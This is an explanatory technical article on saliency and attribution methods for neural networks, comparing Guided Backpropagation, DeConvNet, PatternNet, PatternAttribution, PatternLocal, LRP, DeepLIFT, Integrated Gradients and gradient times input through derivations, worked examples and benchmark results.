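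Both conditions are necessary. The plain gradient keeps the sign of $v_i$, so the filters cancel and leave noise. DeConvNet removes the negative $v_i$ but sums all the filters, including those that point away from the patch, which also gives noise.

Max-pooling approximates the forward ReLU condition that DeConvNet omits. An inactive unit outputs zero, so it is rarely the maximum in its pooling region, and the switches therefore select mostly active units. This is consistent with DeConvNet's failure without switches, which Springenberg and colleagues observed. The approximation is imperfect because the switches also exclude active units that have a stronger neighbour. Nie and colleagues suggest that this might cause the odd textures in DeConvNet's images.

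The result holds only when there are many filters relative to the size of each filter. For filters that cover 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, on the order of a thousand are enough to bring the estimation error below 0.1. A fully connected network, in which every unit takes the whole image as input, would need far more. The proof also assumes that all patches have about the same length $\lVert y \rVert$.

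Experiments on random networks matched these predictions. In a convolutional network with 256 filters, only Guided Backpropagation gave a readable picture, and adding max-pooling made DeConvNet's picture readable too. In a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, all three methods gave noise. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a shrunken image, a fully connected network did worse than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

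*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) later showed that the weights don't have to be normally distributed, as long as they favour no direction. Its version of the theorem also covers Deep Taylor Decomposition's rule for layers that follow a ReLU.

### Trained networks

Nie and colleagues' argument is less rigorous for trained networks, whose weights are not random. Trained filters respond to particular patterns, such as edges, so the reconstruction omits patches that activate no filter. To explain why the class still has so little effect, they compare two randomly chosen units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer. They find that the units' weights have very similar histograms and infer that backpropagating from any unit in the layer gives nearly the same picture. This inference is weak because two units can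 have identical histograms and still attach their large weights to different features.

The experiments on the trained network are more convincing:

- For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, they picked two classes at random and measured the distance between the two maps. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for either signal method.
- They altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the other two hardly changed.
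- They loaded trained weights into the lower layers and left the rest random. Guided Backpropagation's pictures lost more background as more convolutional layers had trained weights. Once the trained weights reached the fifth block of convolutional layers, adding the remaining ones made almost no difference, although the class scores depend on them.

Sensitivity to the class in the distance test doesn't make a map a good explanation, since the gradient also changed with the class in the random network, where there was nothing to explain. But a map that doesn't change with the class can't explain why the network preferred one class to another.

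Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed the result on 200 images. They compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using a similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. Guided Backpropagation, DeConvNet and Deep Taylor Decomposition scored close to 1, while methods such as the gradient and DeepLIFT scored between 0.4 and 0.8. Sixt et al. suggest that the problem had gone largely unnoticed because the standard image collections show one object per picture, so a map that highlights that object looks right whichever class the user asks about.

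Nie and colleagues conclude that the two methods are in principle unrelated to the network's decisions. I think this goes too far. In a trained network, the maps lose background that a simple edge detector keeps, so they reflect what the convolutional layers have learned to filter out. Zheng and colleagues take this view further and read the maps as the input information the model used, rather than as scores. They fed Guided Backpropagation maps back into a classifier of small photographs as if they were images. The original decision was more likely to be correct when the classifier reproduced it from the map alone. The maps therefore contain information the model can use, but I would expect the same of any good partial copy of the image.

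### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use both methods, but no longer routinely. *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (2026), a study of ECG classifiers, includes Guided Backpropagation among its gradient methods. *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) introduces a new attribution method for images and compares it with five standard methods, which are the gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and two versions of Grad-CAM, but not with DeConvNet or Guided Backpropagation. Two papers are too few to show how common either choice is.

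The criticism has also lasted. Sarpong and Commey advise against using Guided Backpropagation alone to support strong claims about a model's reasoning, because randomising the model's weights changes its maps little. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) cites the reconstruction result among several critiques that matter more now that engineers use attributions to correct vision models and steer language models.

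Some of the criticism may apply well beyond the signal methods. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained classifiers to tell cats from dogs, with a translucent watermark that was either a clue to the class, uninformative or absent during training. They ran DeConvNet, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP (a relative of Expected Gradients) and two LRP rules on test images with and without the watermark. All five methods highlighted the watermark whether or not the model had learned to use it, and their maps resembled the output of an edge filter that does not use the model at all. The watermark's presence in the test image explained over 45% of the variation in the importance assigned to its region, while its role in training explained at most 3%.

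## PatternNet and PatternAttribution: learning the signal from data

The weights of a linear model do not necessarily point in the direction of the signal, so Kindermans and colleagues proposed learning that direction from data. They built two methods on this idea. PatternNet shows the estimated signal, and PatternAttribution scores how much each part of that signal contributed to the output.

### Credit for the distractor

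Their argument starts from the two-feature linear model in the first section, in which $x = y\,(1, 0) + \epsilon\,(1, 1)$ is the signal plus the distractor and the weights are $(1, -1)$. With $y = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the input is $(1.5, 0.5)$ and gradient times input gives $(1.5, -0.5)$. Multiplying the weights by the signal alone gives $(1, 0)$. The two answers differ by the weights times the distractor:

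$$(1.5, -0.5) = (1, 0) + (0.5, -0.5)$$

The last term sums to zero, so both sets of scores add up to the output of 1, and a completeness check can't distinguish them. The error also has no upper limit. If $\epsilon = -3$, the input is $(-2, -3)$ and the output is still 1, but gradient times input gives $(-2, 3)$. The feature that carries no information about $y$ gets a large positive score, and the only informative feature gets a negative one.

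Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT give the same scores as gradient times input here if the reference point is zero. If the reference point were the distractor, $(0.5, 0.5)$, they would give $(1, 0)$. PatternAttribution uses this fact by learning an estimate of the distractor as its root point.

The underlying argument comes from earlier work in neuroimaging. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned against interpreting the weights of a linear classifier as a brain map. A model that predicts epilepsy from seizure activity in one brain region may be more accurate if it also uses a noise probe in a healthy region, and a map of the weights will then highlight both regions. Haufe and colleagues called the weights a *filter* and the signal's direction a *pattern*, and gave a formula for converting one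 into the other. Statisticians already called features like the noise probe *suppressor variables*, meaning features that have no statistical relation to the target but improve the prediction by cancelling noise in another feature.

### Estimating the pattern

A signal estimate $S(x)$ should at least produce the right output when the weights are applied to it. This is too weak to identify the signal. In the example, $(2, 1)$ gives an output of 1 just as $(1, 0)$ does, and so do infinitely many other vectors. Kindermans and colleagues therefore look at the remainder, $x - S(x)$. If the estimate has captured the whole signal, the remainder should contain nothing from which the output could be predicted. Their quality measure is

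$$\rho(S) = 1 - \max_v\ \mathrm{corr}\big(w^\top x,\ v^\top (x - S(x))\big)$$

Here $v$ contains the weights that best predict the output from the remainder, and ordinary least squares can find them. A $\rho$ of 1 means that no linear prediction is possible, and lower values mean that the estimate has missed some of the signal.

Maximising $\rho$ leads directly to a formula. Suppose the signal is a fixed direction $a$ scaled by the output, so that $S(x) = a\,y$ with $y = w^\top x$. The remainder $x - a\,y$ has zero covariance with $y$ if

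$$\mathrm{cov}[x, y] = a\,\mathrm{var}(y), \qquad \text{so} \qquad a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[x, y]}{\mathrm{var}(y)}$$

This is the slope from regressing each feature on the output. In the example, the first feature rises one for one with $y$ and the second doesn't vary with it, which gives $a = (1, 0)$. The result agrees with the formula of Haufe and colleagues, although the derivation is different. Here $y$ is the model's output, not the true label, so the pattern describes what this model extracts.

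The table compares three estimators on the example input. The values of $\rho$ assume that $y$ and $\epsilon$ are independent and vary equally.

| What counts as signal | Signal estimate | Attribution | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole input | $(1.5, 0.5)$ | $(1.5, -0.5)$ | undefined |
| The direction of the weights | $(0.5, -0.5)$ | $(0.5, 0.5)$ | 0.55 |
| The linear pattern | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ | 1 |

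Gradient times input corresponds to the first row, since it treats the whole input as signal. DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation implicitly make the assumption in the second row. The measure $\rho$ can't be used to evaluate the first row because subtracting the whole input leaves nothing. More generally, $\rho$ penalises an estimate for omitting signal but not for including distractor. This isn't a problem when the estimate is a fixed direction scaled by the output, but it would make $\rho$ a poor guide for choosing among more flexible estimators.

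### ReLU units and the backward pass

In a deep network, most units feed a ReLU, which outputs zero when $y$ is negative. The weights then only have to cancel the distractor for inputs with positive $y$, and the distractor may look different for the others. Kindermans and colleagues therefore estimate one pattern for each case. The pattern for positive $y$ is

$$a_+ = \frac{\mathbb{E}_+[xy] - \mathbb{E}_+[x]\,\mathbb{E}[y]}{w^\top\mathbb{E}_+[xy] - w^\top\mathbb{E}_+[x]\,\mathbb{E}[y]}$$

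where $\mathbb{E}_+$ averages over inputs with positive $y$ and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all inputs. The pattern for the remaining inputs, $a_-$, has the same form.

Because the formula mixes the two kinds of average, its result depends on the distractor's average. In the example, it recovers $(1, 0)$ if the distractor averages zero, but gives $(1.75, 0.75)$ if the distractor averages 0.5 and $y$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1. Sixt and colleagues restate the formula with $\mathbb{E}_+[y]$ in place of $\mathbb{E}[y]$, which turns the numerator into an ordinary covariance over the active inputs and gives $(1, 0)$ whatever the distractor's average. Implementers should check which version they have, partly because it affects how the patterns respond when every input shifts by a constant.

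Once the patterns are known, both methods run like ordinary backpropagation with different weights. ReLUs block inactive units exactly as they do for the gradient, and neither method needs the extra rectification in Guided Backpropagation. To see the difference between the two, double the signal in the first feature, so that $x = (2y + \epsilon,\ \epsilon)$. The optimal weights are now $(0.5, -0.5)$ and the pattern is $(2, 0)$. For an output of 1:

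| Method | Weights in the backward pass | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $w$ | $(0.5, -0.5)$ |
| PatternNet | $a_+$ | $(2, 0)$ |
| PatternAttribution | $w \odot a_+$ | $(1, 0)$ |

The symbol $\odot$ means feature-by-feature multiplication. PatternNet's result is in the units of the input, where the signal has size 2, while PatternAttribution's is in the units of the output.

PatternAttribution satisfies completeness for a single unit, because $w^\top a_+ = 1$. In a deep network, it can lose some of the total relevance when a unit passes relevance down to another unit that is inactive for the given input, where the ReLU blocks it. Gradient times input avoids this loss because an inactive unit has an activation of zero and therefore gets no share.

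### Tests on VGG-16

Kindermans and colleagues ran their experiments on VGG-16 with ImageNet photographs. They estimated the patterns on half of the training images, fitted the $v$ in the quality measure on the other half, and reported results for the 50,000 validation images. Estimating the patterns took three to four hours on four GPUs. Each explanation then requires one backward pass.

The first test computed $\rho$ for the network's individual units. Random directions removed almost none of the correlation between the remainder and the output. The weights did somewhat better in the first layer, but not much better than random in higher layers. The learned patterns removed far more throughout the network. The linear and two-part patterns did about equally well in all but one of the convolutional layers, and the two-part pattern did best in the fully connected layers. This is good evidence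 that the weights of a real network mostly don't point along the signal, at least if the signal is defined as whatever varies linearly with a unit's output.

In the second test they divided each image into patches of 9 × 9 pixels, ranked the patches by their total attribution, and replaced them one by one with their average colour. After 100 steps this had altered about a sixth of the image. A good attribution should make the network's confidence in its original prediction fall quickly. From worst to best, the rankings were:

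1. random order
2. the linear pattern
3. the direction of the weights
4. the whole input as signal, which amounts to gradient times input
5. the two-part pattern, by a large margin

This only partly confirms the first test, though Kindermans and colleagues read it as confirmation. The linear pattern had clearly beaten the weights on $\rho$, but here it did worse than the weights, and the crude assumption that the whole image is signal slightly beat both. Giving the right answer for linear models was therefore not enough to produce a better attribution for VGG-16, and only treating active units separately brought an improvement. One likely reason is that the linear pattern leaves a good deal of correlation in the fully connected layers.

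Schwarzenberg and Castle (2020), in *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients*, repeated the patch test on VGG-16 with more methods. PatternAttribution again beat gradient times input. It also beat Integrated Gradients, which performed about the same as gradient times input. But PatternAttribution did only about as well as SmoothGrad, Expected Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. The result for Guided Backpropagation does not fit the theory well, because that method makes the same assumption about the signal that had scored poorly on $\rho$.

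### Combining patterns with Integrated Gradients

Schwarzenberg and Castle also point out that PatternAttribution inherits the gradient's problem with saturation. They combined the flat function from the first section with the signal and distractor above:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - (x_1 - x_2)\big)$$

With a signal of 2 and a distractor of 0.5, the input is $(2.5, 0.5)$ and the output is 1. The ReLU is inactive, so PatternAttribution gives both features zero. Integrated Gradients from $(0, 0)$ gives $(1.25, -0.25)$. These attributions sum to the output, but part of them comes from the distractor.

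Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients follows the same line from the reference point to the input as Integrated Gradients, but averages PatternAttribution's modified gradient instead of the ordinary one. It gives $(1.25, 0)$. The second feature correctly scores zero, and saturation no longer reduces the first feature's score to zero. But the scores sum to 1.25 rather than the output of 1, because the method still multiplies by the full value of the first feature, including the distractor, and has removed the negative score that used to balance the excess. It fixes the ranking of the features but loses completeness even in a linear model.

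In the patch test, it outperformed all nine methods that Schwarzenberg and Castle compared it with. Several of those methods have tunable settings, so the margin over them could change with different settings. Schwarzenberg and Castle note that researchers dispute the test, and they recommend trying others.

### Insensitivity to later layers

Sixt and colleagues found a more serious problem for deep networks when they replaced VGG-16's trained weights with random ones, starting from the last layer, and checked whether the maps changed. After the last layer was randomized, PatternAttribution's map sometimes switched sign but otherwise kept its structure, even though that layer determines which class the network predicts.

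Their explanation concerns what happens when many backward steps follow one another. At each layer the backward pass multiplies the relevance by a matrix, so the whole pass multiplies the starting vector $v$ by a product of matrices $C$. If $C$ has rank one, it has the form $c\,\gamma^\top$, and

$$C v = (\gamma^\top v)\, c$$

The result always lies along $c$. The starting vector, which says which class to explain, affects only its size and sign.

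Sixt and colleagues prove that products of matrices without negative entries converge to rank one under mild conditions. This covers Deep Taylor Decomposition and the LRP rules that pass down only positive relevance. Each multiplication replaces the columns with positive mixtures of the previous ones, which draws them together. For example, the columns of

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

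are 37 degrees apart, those of its square are 13 degrees apart, and those of its cube only 4.

The patterns in PatternNet can have negative entries, so the theorem doesn't apply. But PatternNet computes each pattern by multiplying a unit's weights by the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs, and all units with the same inputs share that matrix. Repeated multiplication by a covariance matrix, called power iteration, is a standard way to find the direction in which data vary most. Even one multiplication tilts the patterns towards that common direction. In almost all of VGG-16's pattern matrices, the largest singular value was more than six times the second largest, so one direction dominates. Sixt and colleagues concede that convergence may even be desirable for PatternNet, if the common direction is the signal.

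They have no proof for PatternAttribution, because multiplying weights and patterns feature by feature makes the matrices hard to analyse. The evidence is experimental and comes from a single set of patterns. They started the backward pass from pairs of random vectors and measured how closely the results aligned at each layer, using 200 images and five vectors per image. The cosine similarity, where 1 means identical directions, reached at least 0.99 for every modified rule except DeepLIFT and the LRP rule equivalent to gradient times input. PatternAttribution converged more slowly than PatternNet, but still exponentially.

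DeepLIFT avoids convergence because its rule for linear layers lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. Gradient times input avoids convergence because the gradient doesn't converge.

This casts doubt on the patch test. Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, and covering that object lowers the network's confidence no matter which class the attribution was meant to explain. So PatternAttribution can do best on the test while revealing almost nothing about why the network chose one class over another. Its success suggests that it locates the object well. For questions about the choice of class, gradient times input is the safer of the two, though its maps are noisier.

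### Whether a noise-cancelling feature deserves credit

A different objection applies even to the linear example. The model uses the second feature, since setting it to zero changes the output from 1 to 1.5. Gradient times input captures this effect exactly, with a score of −0.5. A score of zero correctly reflects that the second feature has no relation to $y$ in the data, but it wrongly implies that the model doesn't use the feature to compute its output.

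Supporters of patterns accept the distinction but think most users want to know about the data. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) define the set of features that influence the model and the set that depend statistically on the target. They argue that an explanation should highlight only features from the second set. In their example, a blood marker indicates a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women. A model can diagnose more accurately by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level, even if the disease is equally common in both sexes. A clinician who sees that sex was "important" may wrongly conclude that it's a risk factor.

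The mistake would be natural, and ranking the features doesn't prevent it. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work out the best linear classifier for two features with correlated noise, of which only the first carries the signal. The weights satisfy

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

where $c$ is the correlation and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the noise levels. With a correlation of 0.8 and three times as much noise in the first feature, the useless-looking suppressor gets a weight 2.4 times as large as the informative feature's.

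They then derive the importance that various methods assign to this classifier's features. The gradient, LIME (which fits a simple model around one input) and the usual form of SHAP (which averages a feature's effect over combinations of other features) all assign importance to the suppressor. The pattern gives it exactly zero, as do a few other methods that use the correlations in the data. Tests that remove a feature and measure the damage to the model's performance also assign importance to the suppressor. The patch test is one of these, so it can't settle the dispute, because using it already assumes that importance means influence on the model.

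The clinician's mistake, however, is a reason to label the scores properly, and less clearly a reason to hide the suppressor. If a hospital starts recording patients' sex incorrectly, the diagnoses will get worse, and an engineer looking for the cause needs to know that the model uses sex. The same goes for an auditor checking whether a model relies on a protected characteristic. Sarpong and Commey argue that attribution failures generally arise when someone uses a method to answer a question it wasn't designed for. On that view, patterns suit a scientist who wants to learn about a disease from a model, while gradient times input suits someone who wants to know what the model does with its inputs.

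The proposed definition of importance also excludes features that are informative only in combination, because it requires each feature to depend on the target by itself. Suppose the label indicates whether two features have the same sign, and each feature is positive half the time in either class. Neither feature alone is informative about the label, so the definition excludes both, although together they determine it.

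### Benchmarks with suppressors

Wilming and colleagues tested their 2021 definition on artificial images of 8 × 8 pixels. The signal occupied two blobs on the left. A distractor overlapped the upper blob and extended to the upper right. They trained linear classifiers on 100 datasets of 1,000 images and measured how well each method separated signal pixels from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the strongest signal, the linear pattern, PatternNet and PatternAttribution came close to 1. LIME and two methods that shuffle feature values levelled off at around 0.6, and SHAP, LRP and Deep Taylor Decomposition fell in between. LRP and the shuffling methods assigned more importance to the corner that contained only distractor than to the corner that contained only signal.

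The good scores for patterns are less impressive than they look, because the benchmark defines the correct answer as the signal pattern, which the pattern formula estimates for linear data. PatternNet's map for a single image also looked like its average map over all images and hardly resembled the image itself. This follows from the formula, because in a linear model PatternNet always returns the same direction, and the input changes only its size and sign.

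In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) moved to problems that a linear model mostly can't solve. They placed Tetris-like shapes on noisy backgrounds in 64 × 64-pixel images and compared 16 methods on a linear classifier and two kinds of neural network. Smoothing the background noise correlates neighbouring pixels, which turns some background pixels into suppressors. In most cases this made the explanations worse.

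PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the linear problem, and best on a problem where both shapes always appear in fixed places and the class depends on whether their signs match. They did less well on most of the other nonlinear problems, especially when the shapes moved and rotated. Clark and colleagues suggest that the methods learn the shapes for both classes at once, which is correct when every image contains both. A pattern learned from the whole dataset has no obvious way to adjust to a shape that moves. The other methods were not strong either. With smoothed backgrounds, an edge filter that does not use the model beat nearly all the methods on the moving shapes and on the matching-signs problem.

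That second problem has the gap described above, since no single pixel on its own depends on the class. The benchmark avoids this gap by counting the shapes' pixels as important by construction. *EXACT* (2024), a platform for comparing explanation methods, has since adopted the XAI-TRIS data.

### A local version of the pattern

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, tried to solve the problem of moving and interacting features by learning a separate pattern for each input. Their method, PatternLocal, first fits a linear model that imitates the network near the input, for example with LIME. It then applies the pattern formula to that linear model, giving more weight to training examples that resemble the input:

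$$a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}_{\mathrm{local}}[x, \tilde y]}{\mathrm{var}_{\mathrm{local}}[\tilde y] + \lambda}$$

Here $\tilde y$ is the output of the linear model, and $\lambda$ keeps the estimate stable when few examples are nearby.

Their illustration has two signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and a distractor $d$, which appear in three features as $x = (s_1 + d,\ s_2 - d,\ d)$. The class depends on the sign of $s_1 s_2$, which a model can compute as $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$. With $s_1 = 2$, $s_2 = 1$ and $d = 0.5$, the gradient of this product is $(1, 2, 1)$, so the third feature, which contains only the distractor, gets as much credit as the first. PatternLocal's scores are proportional to $(1, 2, 0)$.

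However, the derivation uses covariances from the whole dataset, which match the local ones only if the neighbourhood is very broad. If all three sources have a variance of 1 and the weighting is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the scores are proportional to $(7, 11, 2)$. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, they approach the gradient again. PatternLocal therefore involves a trade-off between following the model closely around one input and removing the suppressor.

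On the XAI-TRIS data, PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods on the moving shapes and the matching-signs problem, although edge filters matched or beat it on moving shapes with smoothed backgrounds. Gjølbye and colleagues did not compare PatternLocal with PatternNet or PatternAttribution, so the results don't show how much it improves on these predecessors.

The results on brain scans with artificial lesions are mixed. The table gives two errors, and better maps have lower values on both. The distance error measures how far the scores would have to move to match the lesions, and the other error is the share of the total score that falls outside the lesions.

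| Method | Distance error, all scores | Share outside lesions, all scores | Distance error, highest scores only | Share outside lesions, highest scores only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.103 | 0.897 | 0.171 | 0.569 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.167 | 0.803 |
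| Laplace edge filter | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |

With all scores included, PatternLocal did worse than every method in the table except LIME. Gjølbye and colleagues prefer to count only scores above 0.9 out of 1, arguing that people look at the brightest regions. With this cutoff, PatternLocal had the lowest distance error, but Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT still assigned less of their attribution outside the lesions on average, with very large variation between scans. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks. The method also needs training images that line up with one another, as brain scans do but ordinary photographs generally don't.

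## Why gradient times input became the usual comparison method

Gradient times input needs only the model and one input, whereas PatternNet and PatternAttribution need training data and, for a large image classifier, hours of preparation. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, describe gradient-based methods as the fastest and most straightforward, because deep learning libraries already contain the necessary routines. The code that differentiates a network's error with respect to its weights during training can also differentiate a class score with respect to the input. Gradient times input works on any differentiable model.

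LRP and DeepLIFT also take a single backward pass, so they aren't much slower in principle. But each kind of layer needs its own hand-written rule, and Hesse and colleagues point out that such custom code may not run on a GPU. When Shrikumar and colleagues wrote the DeepLIFT paper, they knew of no version of LRP that ran on a GPU, so they compared DeepLIFT with gradient times input, which earlier work had shown to be equivalent to the original LRP rules up to a scaling factor.

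Gradient times input also has no settings to tune. Integrated Gradients needs a reference point and a number of steps, and SmoothGrad needs a noise level and a number of copies. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) left both out of its comparison, partly because a user who doesn't know the correct attribution has no basis for choosing these settings. Gradient times input uses zero as its reference point, which is often questionable, but every paper uses the same one, so nobody can adjust it to make a new method look better.

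### The cost of averaging gradients

For image classifiers, Integrated Gradients may need only 20 steps, the low end of the 20 to 300 usually recommended. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) applies the method to the internal feature maps of three classifiers. The rankings from 20 steps had a correlation above 0.998 with those from 300. For one classifier, InceptionV3, using 20 steps cut the time for one concept-class pair from almost 24 minutes to about three and a half.

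Language models tend to need more steps. In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), the scores for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models stabilized after about 500 steps, and the Qwen model needed 1,000. Using many reference points multiplies the number of gradient evaluations. One calculation in *XU-RS* (2026) covers 128 reference points, with 512 steps for most of them and 2,048 for five. That takes 73,216 gradient evaluations, while gradient times input takes one.

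Some researchers therefore use both methods. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) uses Integrated Gradients to find groups of hidden units that act together, then gradient times input to map them onto the input, because Integrated Gradients would take too much computation at that step.

The difference in computing time matters most when a developer uses attributions during training, for example to penalise a model for relying on unwanted features, because every training step needs new attributions. Hesse and colleagues estimated that training a ResNet-50 this way on one GPU would take about 130 times as long with Expected Gradients and 32 reference points as with gradient times input.

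### Why basic LRP gives the same scores

Gradient times input takes little compute, but that alone wouldn't make it a good comparison method. Several of the elaborate methods also reduce to it under certain conditions. Shrikumar and colleagues proved this for LRP in 2016, and the proof is short enough to give in full.

Take a network of ReLU units, in which unit $j$ receives $z_j$ (bias included) and outputs $x_j$. The LRP rule that includes the bias in the denominator is

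$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\, x_i}{z_j}\, R_j$$

The claim is that every unit's relevance equals its activation times the gradient, $R_j = x_j\, \partial F/\partial x_j$. This holds at the output, because LRP starts with the class score $F$ as the relevance, and the derivative of $F$ with respect to itself is 1. Now suppose it holds in one layer. Substituting it into the rule gives, for the layer below,

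$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\, x_i}{z_j}\; x_j\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j} = x_i \sum_j w_{ji}\, \frac{x_j}{z_j}\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j}$$

The ratio $x_j / z_j$ is 1 if unit $j$ is active, because then $x_j = z_j$, and 0 if it is inactive, because then $x_j = 0$. These values match the derivative of the ReLU, so the sum on the right is the chain rule for $\partial F / \partial x_i$. The claim therefore holds in the layer below and, by repetition, in every layer down to the input. The argument also holds for max-pooling, because LRP and the gradient both pass everything to the unit with the largest value.

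The proof depends on details that papers don't always report. If the rule leaves the bias out of the denominator, the activations no longer cancel. If LRP starts from the class probability instead of the score, all the attributions change by a common factor. Practical versions of LRP also add a small number $\varepsilon$ to the denominator to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. This reduces the relevance that passes through weakly active units, so the equivalence is exact only as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero.

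*Training with Explanations Alone* (2024) reports that image classifiers trained to keep their attributions off the background resisted misleading backgrounds better when the attributions came from LRP with a non-zero $\varepsilon$ than when they came from gradient times input.

### Four methods in one form

Ancona and colleagues extended this result to a small family of methods that multiply the input, or its difference from the reference point, by a gradient. The methods differ in the quantity that backpropagation uses at each nonlinearity $f$. For the ordinary gradient, this is the derivative $f'(z)$. In the table, $z'$ is the value of $z$ at the reference point.

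| Method | Multiplies | Quantity at each nonlinearity |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | $x_i$ | $f'(z)$ |
| LRP (bias in the denominator) | $x_i$ | $f(z)/z$ |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale rule) | $x_i - x'_i$ | $\big(f(z) - f(z')\big)/(z - z')$ |
| Integrated Gradients | $x_i - x'_i$ | $f'(z)$, with the whole gradient averaged along the line from $x'$ to $x$ |

The last column shows when the methods are equivalent. For a ReLU, $f(z)/z$ equals $f'(z)$, which gives the result just proved. DeepLIFT's ratio becomes the one in LRP when the network has no biases, the reference point is zero, and $f(0) = 0$, because $z'$ and $f(z')$ are then zero at every unit. With a zero reference point, gradient times input, LRP and DeepLIFT therefore all give the same scores for a ReLU network without biases.

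The methods differ for other nonlinearities. At $z = 2$, a tanh unit is almost flat and its derivative is 0.07, while the ratio $f(z)/z$, its average slope between 0 and 2, is 0.48. LRP and DeepLIFT therefore pass down almost seven times as much as gradient times input. For a sigmoid, which equals 0.5 at zero, the ratio becomes unusable near zero. At $z = 0.01$ it is about 50, while the derivative is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP gave no meaningful attributions on networks with sigmoid units, because a few features received nearly all the credit.

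### Integrated Gradients in networks without biases

Integrated Gradients looks like the method least likely to reduce to a single gradient, since the averaging is its main idea. Hesse and colleagues showed that the averaging makes no difference if the reference point is zero and the network satisfies $F(\alpha x) = \alpha F(x)$ for every positive $\alpha$, which ReLU networks without biases do. Differentiating both sides with respect to $x_i$ gives

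$$\alpha\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(\alpha x) = \alpha\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

and dividing by $\alpha$ shows that the gradient at $\alpha x$ is the same as the gradient at $x$. The points $\alpha x$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 form the line along which Integrated Gradients takes its average, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(\alpha x)\, d\alpha = x_i\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

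Their theorem is slightly more general. If $F(\alpha x) = \alpha^k F(x)$ for some $k \geq 1$, Integrated Gradients equals gradient times input divided by $k$. For example, the product $x_1 x_2$ has $k = 2$, so at $(1, 1)$ Integrated Gradients gives $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and gradient times input gives $(1, 1)$. The two methods always rank the features the same way, even though their totals differ.

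The result covers convolutional and fully connected layers, ReLUs and their leaky variants, average and max-pooling, and skip connections, as long as every bias is zero. Hesse and colleagues found that removing the biases lowered the accuracy of their ImageNet classifiers by at most about 1.4 points. It made almost no difference for a small network that predicted from medical records whether people would be alive ten years later.

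They also tested attribution quality on AlexNet without biases. In one test, they blurred the least important features first and measured how high the class score stayed. Gradient times input scored 7.38, the same as Integrated Gradients with 128 steps, as the theorem implies. The plain gradient scored 3.87 and random attributions 3.81. Hesse and colleagues did not report gradient times input on the ordinary AlexNet, so this test doesn't show how much the biases would have lowered its score.

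On the medical data, Hesse and colleagues trained networks on only 100 people at a time and used attributions to encourage the networks to rely on few features. Expected Gradients needed about 32 reference points to match gradient times input on the network without biases. With more than 32, Expected Gradients did slightly better, which they explain by the fixed zero reference point and missing biases in the gradient times input setup.

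### What a gap between the methods measures

A function of two features shows how the methods come apart:

$$F(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 + b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

At the input $(3, 1)$, both units are active whether the bias $b$ is 0, −1 or 1. The gradient is $(1, -1) + (0, 1) = (1, 0)$ in all three cases, so gradient times input is $(3, 0)$. For the other methods that need a reference point, it is $(0, 0)$.

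| Bias $b$ | Output | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT | LRP without the bias in the denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | $(3, 0)$ | $(3, 0)$ | $(3, 0)$ | $(3, 0)$ |
| −1 | 2 | $(3, 0)$ | $(1.5, 0.5)$ | $(1.5, 0.5)$ | $(1.5, 0.5)$ |
| 1 | 4 | $(3, 0)$ | $(3, 0)$ | $(3, 0)$ | $(4.5, -0.5)$ |

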